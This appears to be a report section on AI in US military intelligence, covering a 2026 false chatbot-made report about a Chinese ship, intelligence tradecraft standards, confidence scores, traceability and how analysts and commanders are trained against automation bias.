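In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Citing four people familiar with the episode, CNN revealed in September that the report was wrong and that an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

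The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which oversees American special forces in the region, and asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to CNN, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

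Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to a CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

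#### What remains unknown

The public does not know what the ship was carrying. CNN could not find out, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, adds that the ship's destination is also unknown. Outsiders must therefore rely on the sources' claim that the report was false. The public accounts also do not name the chatbot or reproduce the analyst's question, both of which would matter. "Could this cargo have a nuclear use?" invites a different answer from "What is this cargo?", because many ordinary industrial parts could have a nuclear use.

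Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also not known how officials found the error. A rule may have required someone to verify the intelligence before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, but late. Or an officer may have happened to ask an awkward question. Only the first explanation would be fairly reassuring, but the published facts fit both.

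Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment, but Schuler writes that they did not respond.

#### Who relied on the machine

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible in the analyst's case, because the analyst had intelligence on the manifest, accepted a wrong answer about it and passed it on. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, and a mistaken reading of a cargo list would fit. But the bias is not established unless the material in front of the analyst contradicted the chatbot, or the analyst had good reason to doubt it. If the manifest used technical vocabulary that the analyst could not interpret, the mistake may have been not asking an expert.

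The evidence does not suggest that the commanders showed automation bias. They apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they cannot have trusted the conclusion more because it came from a machine. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in a format they had good reason to respect. Training them to be wary of AI would have made no difference unless the report had disclosed that AI was used. Stating where the identification came from would have helped, and US standards for analysts already call for reports to describe their sources.

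Citing two kinds of intelligence may also have given readers false reassurance. The intercepted signals might have shown only that the ship existed and who owned it, with the chatbot supplying the connection to weapons. But a reader who sees them in the same report as open-source information may assume that both point to nuclear components. Officials could find this out only by checking the original material, which they apparently did.

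Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question or explain where their data came from long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its origins. The case supports her insofar as a chatbot wrote both the conclusion and the document. An analyst writing the report without a chatbot might have noticed how little evidence there was. This is speculation, though, and many analysts have written confidently on thin evidence without AI.

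CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services share no standard guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The claim about earlier errors may be more important than the near miss itself, but the published summaries give no number, dates or consequences for those errors.

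### The limits of case evidence

Anyone who studies these cases already knows how they ended, which makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who were not told. Similarly, a playground in Minab is hard to overlook in a photograph captioned as the site of a school, but an analyst working through hundreds of images would have seen a walled building labelled "military" beside a naval base.

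Investigators can reduce this problem by showing the same material to people who do not know the outcome. For Minab, they could mix the original file with files on real military sites and ask experienced analysts which ones they would approve. If nine in ten analysts rejected the school, the officers who approved it were unusually careless or rushed. Disciplining those officers would do little to prevent another such strike if nine in ten analysts approved it too. Fogarty and the British board could not do quite this because a combat centre under fire is difficult to recreate. A targeting file is easier to reproduce because it contains only documents and images.

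Selection bias distorts inquiries, as it does other reports from wars. All four cases are known because they ended in deaths or came close to an armed clash. Missed threats probably get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad.

There is less evidence about the 2026 cases than the number of articles suggests. At least five outlets repeated the story of the Chinese ship, but all of them were summarising CNN, which had four sources. Counting them as separate confirmations would be the same mistake analysts make when they treat two reports based on one drone video as independent. The evidence on Minab is slightly better because Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times both reported that an analyst's note was missed, although they may have spoken to some of the same officials.

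Anonymous sources can be truthful and still have reasons to emphasise one cause over another. An official who opposed the cuts to the civilian-harm teams may stress the cuts. Officers who approved the target may prefer to talk about the software. The software's maker has a commercial interest in blaming the data. The public cannot correct for these motives without knowing who said what. Fogarty's inquiry had less of this problem because he could check the crew's accounts against the ship's recordings, and he found contradictions.

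The most important missing figure is the number of errors that people caught. The Patriot panel could compare two lost aircraft with 41,000 sorties, but nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports American analysts wrote in the spring of 2026, or how many of them a colleague sent back. The ship case could have been the one failure among 10,000 sound reports or among ten. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that collects confidential accounts of near misses in civil aviation, so that investigators can learn from errors that crews corrected in time. With a similar log of AI mistakes that analysts and officers caught, investigators could see which checks catch them, and how late.

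## How analysts' standards and methods change

In both the Minab strike and the near miss with the Chinese ship, the intelligence already contained the mistake when it reached a commander. American analysts have long worked under written standards that should catch such mistakes. The officials who wrote those standards could assume that a person had read the sources and drafted the conclusion, but software now does part of both jobs.

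### What Directive 203 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved revisions in 2015 and 2023.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) contains nine rules of tradecraft, four of which bear directly on machine-made intelligence. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including their age and any chance of deception. They must also state and explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternatives.

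These rules divide uncertainty into likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and analysts express it in fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

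An assessment of the truck under the trees that follows these rules might read: "At 09:40 a drone filmed a large truck through tree cover. The truck is likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one video, and because an intercepted call mentions a water delivery to the same spot. The truck could also be a water tanker or a decoy. Hoses or a queue of people would point to a tanker."

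On a commander's screen, a truck may appear as a box labeled "launcher". ODNI lets agencies adapt how they apply the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, which is sensible because there is no time to read a paragraph on alternatives when a missile is in flight. But targeting software delivers much of its output in very short formats, where caveats are the first thing to be cut.

### How software meets or breaks the rules

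Agencies have moved quickly towards software that drafts text. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian research organisation, found that managers of analysts had banned or severely limited generative AI. By April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, was promising analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He also said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

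Software can make sources easier to describe by automatically attaching the time, place and sensor to every item, but it can also hide them. A drafted sentence such as "imagery and signals indicate a launcher" may combine a clear photograph of a truck with an intercept that mentions no launcher. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, points out that a language model has to cite its sources accurately before analysts can verify what it writes. Even an accurate citation helps only if the analyst opens the document and finds that it supports the sentence.

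A database can easily obscure the difference between information and judgement. "A truck stood under the trees at 09:40" is information, while "the truck is a launcher" is a judgement, even when a computer-vision model made it. If the software stores the label "launcher" next to the time and the coordinates, a later reader may take all three for observations. An analyst who doubted the label cannot warn that reader unless the record has a field for recording doubt.

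Software should be good at generating alternative explanations. Participants in the Turing study suggested using AI to challenge assessments and offer other viewpoints, and a language model can list ten explanations for a truck in seconds. But these may resemble the "two throwaways" that planners add to a commander's favourite plan. ODNI asks analysts to list alternatives and to identify what evidence would make each more or less likely. Image software can also hide an alternative it has already scored. If a model scores a truck 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.40 for "tanker" but the display shows only the top label, the analyst won't know that "tanker" was a close second.

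Another of the nine rules requires analysts to explain any change in a major judgement. A language model that redrafts an assessment every hour may write "likely" in one draft and "very likely" in the next without any new evidence, because its wording varies. A reader would reasonably assume that new evidence had prompted the change.

Using AI to check drafts against the standards, as the CIA plans to do, could catch missing source descriptions and mixed-up terms. It is less useful for catching a mistaken judgement that is presented correctly. Eight of the nine standards concern how analysts reason and present their work, and only one concerns whether the judgement is accurate. A language model can write "we have moderate confidence, based on two sources" whether or not anyone has weighed them, and the sentence will pass a check of its form.

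### Newer directives on AI

In December 2024, ODNI announced a standard for how officers should cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Citing the model shows readers which tool the analyst used, but they also need the material the tool drew on.

A broader ODNI directive, number 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, followed in January 2025. It holds intelligence staff responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable and, where relevant, design AI so that staff can comply with Directive 203 and with Directive 206,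 which governs sourcing.

These rules address the main faults described above, but they have gaps. Agencies may skip the notice to recipients for operational or security reasons, which could cover a good deal of wartime intelligence. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who used such a chatbot would still have to describe the sources under the older rules, but would not have to disclose the AI.

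Since then, the political pressure has been to move faster. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI and other technology, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June directs ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies.

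### One report in three places

Losing traceability can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a warehouse holds missile parts. An informant then reports seeing them there. The analyst judges that the informant would be four times as likely to report this if the parts were there as if they were not.

To update the estimate, the analyst converts 10 per cent into odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by four. This gives odds of 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31 per cent.

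Now suppose that the database has three entries about the warehouse: the informant's report, an allied service's summary of that report, and a map entry that software created from the summary. If the software treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by four three times:

| Entries treated as independent | Odds | Probability | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | Very unlikely |
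| One | 4 to 9 | 31% | Unlikely |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% | Likely |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% | Very likely |

The assessment has gone from "unlikely" to "very likely", although nobody has learned anything since the informant spoke.

A language model drafting a report would probably write that "multiple reports place missile parts at the warehouse" rather than multiply the odds, leaving the reader to multiply them informally. This is harder to catch than a wrong number because the sentence is, in a sense, true.

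Analysts can prevent the error by tracing every entry back to the original observation and counting observations instead of entries. A repeat sometimes adds a little evidence. If the allied service also interviewed the informant and found his story consistent, the analyst might multiply the odds by a further 1.5, giving odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent. That is far below the 64 per cent that an independent second report as strong as the first would justify.

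Software could do this tracing better than people if every entry carried an identifier for the original observation, since it could then group thousands of entries at once. Matching entries by wording is a poor substitute because a summary may share few words with the original. Agencies also hide informants' identities, so neither the analyst nor the software may be able to detect that two reports came from the same person.

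AI adds a new way for reports to multiply. If an agency stores a machine-written summary as a record, another model may later cite it as a source. Hughes and colleagues describe a related loop, in which a biased model influences what an agency collects and the resulting data increases the model's confidence. For example, a model that wrongly associates a valley with launchers might lead the agency to send more drones there. The drones would film more trucks, and the model would label some of them launchers.

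### A model's score and an analyst's confidence

Computer-vision software often displays a number that its developers call "confidence", and analysts may be tempted to copy it into a report. The number measures something different from either kind of uncertainty in Directive 203.

If a model scores a truck 0.97 for "launcher" and is well calibrated, about 97 in 100 objects with that score are launchers, as long as the new pictures resemble the ones its developers tested it on. But the commander wants to know whether a launcher is there now. If the picture is two days old, and launchers in the area stay in one place that long about three times in ten, the chance is 0.97 × 0.3, or 29 per cent (ignoring the possibility that another launcher has arrived). The analyst should therefore write "unlikely" despite the model's high score.

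The analyst's confidence depends on where the figure of three in ten came from. If the force has tracked launchers there for months, the analyst can have high confidence in the 29 per cent. If the figure is a guess, confidence should be low, even though the likelihood is the same. Confidence can also be high when the likelihood is near 50 per cent. For example, anyone who has examined an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even.

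A model cannot calculate this kind of confidence from the picture alone, because the confidence also depends on how old the picture is, whether the enemy uses decoys, how reliable the other sources are and what nobody has looked for. More elaborate software could account for some of these factors, but an analyst would then have to judge how well it did so.

Hughes and colleagues propose a procedure for translating a model's technical measures into the wording of a report. Analysts would first reduce details such as error rates and the origin of the training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. They would then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would influence the words they choose to express likelihood and confidence in the final assessment. British analysts also use standard scales for these words.

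The procedure would spare ministers a page of statistics, but it rates only the model's general record. A model with an excellent record may still be processing an old picture or an unfamiliar landscape, so the analyst has to adjust for the case at hand before writing anything. The record can also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data.

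### The analyst's new tasks

Analysts used to spend most of their time finding and collating material. DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* reports a prediction that analysts who combine several kinds of intelligence will move from gathering data to validating and fusing it. Validating and fusing data involve several kinds of work that are easy to skip.

Analysts have to word their searches to allow for the model's labelling errors. A search for "launchers in this district since Monday" returns only what the model labelled as launchers. To find a launcher that the model mistook for a lorry, the analyst has to search for large vehicles of any kind. Hughes and colleagues warn that software tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same part of the data and ignore the rest.

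Links between records also need checking. Software may link a schoolteacher's phone to a suspected fighter because the two people have the same name. A date of birth or a home address might settle the question, but the analyst first has to notice that the link is a guess, and a diagram shows the same line for a confirmed identity as for a similar spelling.

Finding what the system left out is probably the hardest of these tasks, because nothing on the screen prompts analysts to look. They can estimate how much it missed by checking a random sample of unmarked images. Suppose the software leaves 10,000 images unmarked, and an analyst examines 200 of them at random and finds two launchers. The best estimate is that the software missed about 100 launchers in all, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360. Even if the analyst found none, the software could still have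 missed around 150. A small sample therefore gives only a rough estimate, but that is much better than assuming that unmarked images are empty.

Analysts cannot check every AI output. Whitworth (2025), then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, speaks of millions of detections a day in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. At one minute each, checking a single million would take more than 2,000 analysts an eight-hour shift. Hughes and colleagues write that corroborating AI outputs by hand can use up the time that the AI saved. An agency that wants both speed and checking has to choose which outputs a person should check, and a wrong link matters more in a target file than in a shipping report.

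### How British officials reacted to AI intelligence

The Turing study is one of the few public accounts of how people in this profession respond to AI. Its researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in 2023 and 2024. They also ran an exercise about election security for 16 senior officials, who received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning system.

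The officials scrutinised this intelligence much more than they usually would. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would start an investigation based on its output, but they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret before taking serious action. They also disagreed about how much technical detail they needed. The participants with technical knowledge led the discussion and others struggled to keep up, including one who said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

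The officials' behaviour in the British exercise is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and it resembles that of the Israeli officers who approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI. But the exercise cannot establish aversion, because the researchers compared the officials' behaviour with what is normal for other intelligence and did not give a second group the same assessments with a human analyst's name on them.

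The setting also encouraged caution, because the officials knew that researchers were watching, had a technical expert in the room and could discuss the evidence. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out tactical and operational decisions, the kind a targeting cell makes. Familiarity may have changed attitudes since then, as the researchers expected. The study is better evidence of what officials ask for when they have time than of what a duty officer accepts when tired or rushed.

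### Keeping the caveat attached

A caveat is useful only if it reaches the decision-maker. The Butler Review of 2004 found that key judgements about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The British government then created a professional head for intelligence assessment. The current standards for that role (PHIA, 2025) require analysts to reference their products fully so that others can audit them.

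NGA labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said in June 2025 that the label is there so that commanders, the defence secretary and the president know no human hands have touched what they are looking at and can ask further questions. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine performed, such as interpreting the image or only sending out the result. Software fills in the matrix for each product.

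The matrix improves on a general warning because a commander should worry much less about a product that a person interpreted and a machine distributed than about one that a machine interpreted. If the report about the Chinese ship had carried such a label, commanders would have known earlier what they learned only at the last moment.

Still, the label identifies the source of the work but not its quality. A machine may be more reliable than a tired analyst at counting aircraft on a runway, but much less reliable at recognising a truck through leaves. NGA also accredits models that meet its standards. By May 2025 it had accredited two, including one used in its own version of Maven. A commander would learn more from the label if it also gave the model's error rate on similar images.

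Opinions differ on when analysts should disclose their use of AI. Directive 505 calls for disclosure when AI produced or substantially influenced the data. Participants in the Turing study generally thought that most final reports need only say that AI was used, and that even this can be unnecessary when its role was minor. They reasoned that the analyst has already taken the model's limits into account. Hughes and colleagues also heard that describing a tool in detail might lead readers to give it too much weight.

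That reasoning works if the analyst has done the checking. If nobody has, the reader is the last person who might, but first needs to know that there is something to check. For targets, the stronger case is for disclosure, with detail a click away, much as Hughes and colleagues recommend technical annexes for readers who want them. A brief line such as "label from one image, two days old, no second source" would serve a commander better than a score of 0.97. But the line has to stay attached when an officer moves the target from the analyst's screen into the strike workflow. A label at the edge of a document will be lost if the officer copies only the coordinates.

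### Time for judgement and contact with evidence

Supporters of these tools argue that they free analysts to think. Whitworth said that if computers take over the work that suits them, people can get better at their own. He reported 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors in one of NGA's maritime offices, which handles 1,100 automated messages a day. Hughes and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, roughly a fifth of the working year. They also argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach professional standards, since analysts must draw on all relevant information and can no longer read it all.

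The opposing argument is that analysts learn to judge material by handling it. Someone who has sorted through a week of intercepts knows which speakers exaggerate, what an ordinary day sounds like and how much of the traffic is missing. Even an accurate summary contains little of this. Analysts also think by drafting. Ellis said that the CIA's software would not think for its analysts, but an analyst who starts from a machine's key judgement may spend her time improving a conclusion she would not have reached herself. Hughes and colleagues list this risk as anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on the first piece of information.

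Some people who favour the technology share the concern. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends a plan to prevent analysts from losing skills as they adopt AI. Whitworth himself wants people with long experience, in some cases more than 40 years, to coach the models, because they developed an intuition for the work by looking at imagery before software could do it for them.

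How much judgement analysts lose by relying on software depends on the task. They lose little by letting it sort shipping notices or translate routine documents. They risk losing more when it decides which vehicles look suspicious, because they will have to make that judgement themselves when the software fails.

It also depends on what agencies do with the time they save. An analyst who gains 45 days could spend them reading raw reports and testing alternatives, or could produce more. Whitworth said that NGA's key publication rates had risen nearly eightfold in three years. Unless its staff grew almost as fast, people now spend much less time on each product. That may be a good tradeoff for maps and shipping notices. An agency could test whether it is also a good one for targets by giving two groups of analysts the same cases, one group with the raw material and the other with the machine's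 summary, and comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

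## How analysts and commanders are trained

A course on decision support can teach people to operate the software, to know when it fails, or to do the task without it. People can learn in a few minutes how to open a target file, but they need longer to learn to ask how old it is. The US Army's shortest courses on Maven mostly teach people to operate it.

### The Army's Maven courses

In the last full week of February 2026, instructors and staff at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, home of the Army's staff college, learned how to teach Maven. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes the plan that followed, which included a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate the system. The college also intends to add Maven to its core curriculum for mid-career officers.

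By June the operator course was down to six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The centre also offers a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for "builders", who make dashboards and other applications. That month it trained 12 soldiers from a support unit in Puerto Rico, whose operator course focused on maps and layers of data. The article says that Maven flags targets in real time but mentions no lesson on wrong flags and no final test.

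Three drafts bearing the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF) are more detailed. They are unofficial and appear on a website outside the military's own domain. Their authenticity is unconfirmed, so they may not describe courses the command actually runs.

The first, USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026), sets out an eight-hour course for all personnel. Trainees log in, filter tables, build a chart and export data. One 45-minute session covers both how to query the AI tool and the limits of its answers. In the final test, each trainee looks up the readiness of three battalions' equipment and must pass five of six tasks. The syllabus notes that the test covers "interface use, not trusting the AI output". Trainees must check when the data was last updated, which is a useful habit, but they don't have to decide whether it is too old to use.

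USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 4A* (2026) covers failure much better. It describes a three-day course for intelligence staff and targeting officers who have passed three earlier courses. Trainees practise reading timestamps, tracing data to its source and spotting feeds that have stopped updating. In the four-hour final exercise, they prepare a map and a list of targets for a meeting, and after 90 minutes the main source of reports on one area stops reporting. A trainee who then briefs the area as "clear" fails automatically, because the correct status is "unknown". The evaluator also asks how the trainee knows that a target is confirmed.

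This is a good test for omission errors, because an empty map looks the same whether the enemy has left or the feed has failed. It does not test the harder case, in which every feed works but the software bases a plausible recommendation on an old record.

USAREUR-AF's *Maven Smart System Training & Information Hub* (2026) outlines a one-day course for battalion commanders and above, in place of the operator course. Commanders watch the software without using it, and learn what to ask about the age and sources of its data. The outline lists no test. A commander trained this way would know some good questions but would not have practiced judging the answers.

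### Staff colleges and West Point

The staff college teaches more about the technology itself. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective that 130 officers took in 2026. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in operations. The instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it jams. The officers learned how language models work, and each finished by building an AI agent for a problem in their next unit. A Zambian officer built one that helps soldiers understand doctrine. Building an agent shows that an officer can make the technology work, but the officer may still miss its errors. These are harder to notice than a jammed rifle because a language model writes just as fluently when it invents a fact.

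At the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, a three-day module in July 2025 covered AI theory, ethics, practical tools and leadership in ten and a half hours of class. Yandura (2025), in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, quotes a British intelligence officer who had thought of AI as "just a data point" and came to see it as "an imperative". Students seem to have left keener to use AI. That may have helped those who had been avoiding good tools, but Yandura reports no measure of whether students became better at spotting bad answers.

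Some courses teach scepticism. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, groups in the staff college's November 2025 wargame discussed and validated the AI's results. Graduates of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate* should be able to identify the limits of particular techniques and how an adversary can manipulate the examples a model receives. Smith's *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (2026) describes a two-day course in which Army War College teachers helped National Guard soldiers and civilian staff find where AI can responsibly improve their work.

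All first-year cadets at West Point, beginning with the class of 2029, take an introductory course in computing, cyberspace and AI, according to *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The academy's theme for 2024–25, "The Human and the Machine", was much less formal. West Point's *Annual Intellectual Theme* describes talks, podcasts and other events, with Elon Musk as the opening speaker.

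The main courses cover the three aims very unevenly:

| Course | Test at the end | Operating the software | Knowing when it fails | Doing the task without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven operator course | None mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Draft user course | Six practical tasks | Yes | Part of one session | Not mentioned |
| Draft intelligence course | Four-hour exercise | Yes | Yes, for old or missing data | Not mentioned |
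| Draft senior leaders' course | None listed | Demonstration only | Questions to ask | Not mentioned |
| Staff college elective | Building an AI agent | Yes | Indirectly, through how models work | Not mentioned |

The empty last column is a concern because Maven needs a network, computing power and electricity, which an enemy will try to cut. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* that forces should practise both with and without AI, just as they kept teaching the map and compass after satellite navigation arrived. Hay makes the same comparison in his article for the Modern War Institute.

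The comparison understates the difficulty, because a soldier with a compass can still walk the whole route, but a cell of 20 people cannot do by hand what once took a staff of 2,000. Training without the software therefore has to cover deciding which targets to drop, as well as how to assess the rest.

### Whether training reduces automation bias

The simplest form of training is a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI-assisted groups had an AI's advice on 60 pictures, then judged 25 more alone. The AI's mistakes were all of the same type.

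In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Those who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without it.

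In the task behind the third result, people could apply a clear rule well on their own, so the AI had little to add, and the result doesn't show that a force would do better without AI. The wording effect may not be universal. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments in which both ways of stating the accuracy made people less willing to accept advice, with no difference between them. Still, an instructor could easily say "one in five of these labels is wrong" instead of "80 per cent accurate".

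Seeing an aid fail during training seems to make people more careful than being told that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment, the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. With only 24 people, the experiment could show little about how many wrong diagnoses each group would accept.

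Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less, and they warn that this can turn into excessive reluctance to follow it. The Australian trainee gunners reacted similarly to their first wrong label. A course that shows only failures may therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion, so trainees also need to see cases in which the machine is right and they are wrong.

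Training for analysts outside the United States offers some indirect evidence. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to 71 analysts who assess dangers such as war, terrorism and floods for an unnamed European government, and to 118 master's students. The session combined a talk about biases with a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Participants answered questions before and after the training, and afterward both groups showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

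This is relevant because an analyst who starts from the label "launcher" may look only for signs of a launcher. But Heerma van Voss and colleagues did not test reliance on a machine, and they had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. Analysts also still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions after the session.

Hay points out that the Army lacks evidence of its own. He describes a NASA experiment in which flight crews using an electronic checklist with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less with each other before acting. Training individuals might not fix that, because part of the failure was in how the crews communicated. Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, for example by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones.

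### Why the West Point comparison does not settle the matter

Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians. The study does not show that training caused the difference, although Defense One reported it under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Proving that training helped would require comparing trained cadets with untrained ones. Kahn and colleagues did not test the cadets on arrival or analyse which courses each had taken, so the gap may reflect whom West Point admits.

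The timing also weakens the case that the academy's AI teaching lowered the cadets' error rate. The cadets answered in May 2025, before the class of 2029 arrived, so none of them had taken the new compulsory course as first-years. They had been at West Point for the year of talks on people and machines, but attending a talk by a general is unlikely to have halved their error rate.

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious than the headline, telling Defense One that the result suggests training "could be effective" and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

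West Point could fairly easily find out whether its AI course makes cadets less likely to follow wrong recommendations. It could test new cadets on arrival, randomly assign half to take the course in the autumn and the rest in the spring, and test everyone again before the spring course. If each cadet saw one wrong recommendation, and training cut the share who followed it from 18 to 9 per cent, about 220 cadets in each half would usually be enough to detect the effect, and an entering class has well over a thousand.

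### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the introduction, doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which these experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

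The study had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost the ability to see polyps or had just become less attentive without the AI. Inattention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Searching for polyps is quite similar to searching drone video, since both involve watching moving images for a small, irregular shape that is usually absent. The finding is therefore a good reason to test video analysts in the same way. The size of the drop can't be assumed to be the same for analysts, because their targets may be hidden under netting and they may use their software every day for years. The study also provides little evidence about commanders, whose judgement involves much more than spotting shapes.

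People can learn a machine's mistakes. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after they stopped using it, although the AI's errors were noticeable and people could do the task well unaided. An analyst who has confirmed thousands of a model's labels might likewise learn to repeat its errors in identifying launchers. An exercise with the software switched off would not reveal this if the instructor's answer key came from the same model.

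### How junior analysts learn

New analysts may never acquire the skills that experienced analysts can lose through automation. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by doing routine work that a senior colleague corrected. After marking several thousand ordinary lorries, they know what one looks like from above, in snow, or with its load covered. If software sorts the easy pictures and passes on only the doubtful ones, juniors start with the hardest cases. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators supervise work they have never done.

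Automating staff work can also deprive junior officers of practice they learn from. Stenson (2026), in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, describes a project by Jeffrey Chamberlain, who leads nine writers producing operations orders for an Army training organisation. He wants AI to draft these orders from a large collection of old ones, so that leaders can stop doing what he calls "nugwork" and concentrate on planning. That would save experienced officers a lot of tedious work. But a lieutenant who writes the fuel section of an order learns how far the lorries can go and who depends on them, and might never ask if the section arrives already written.

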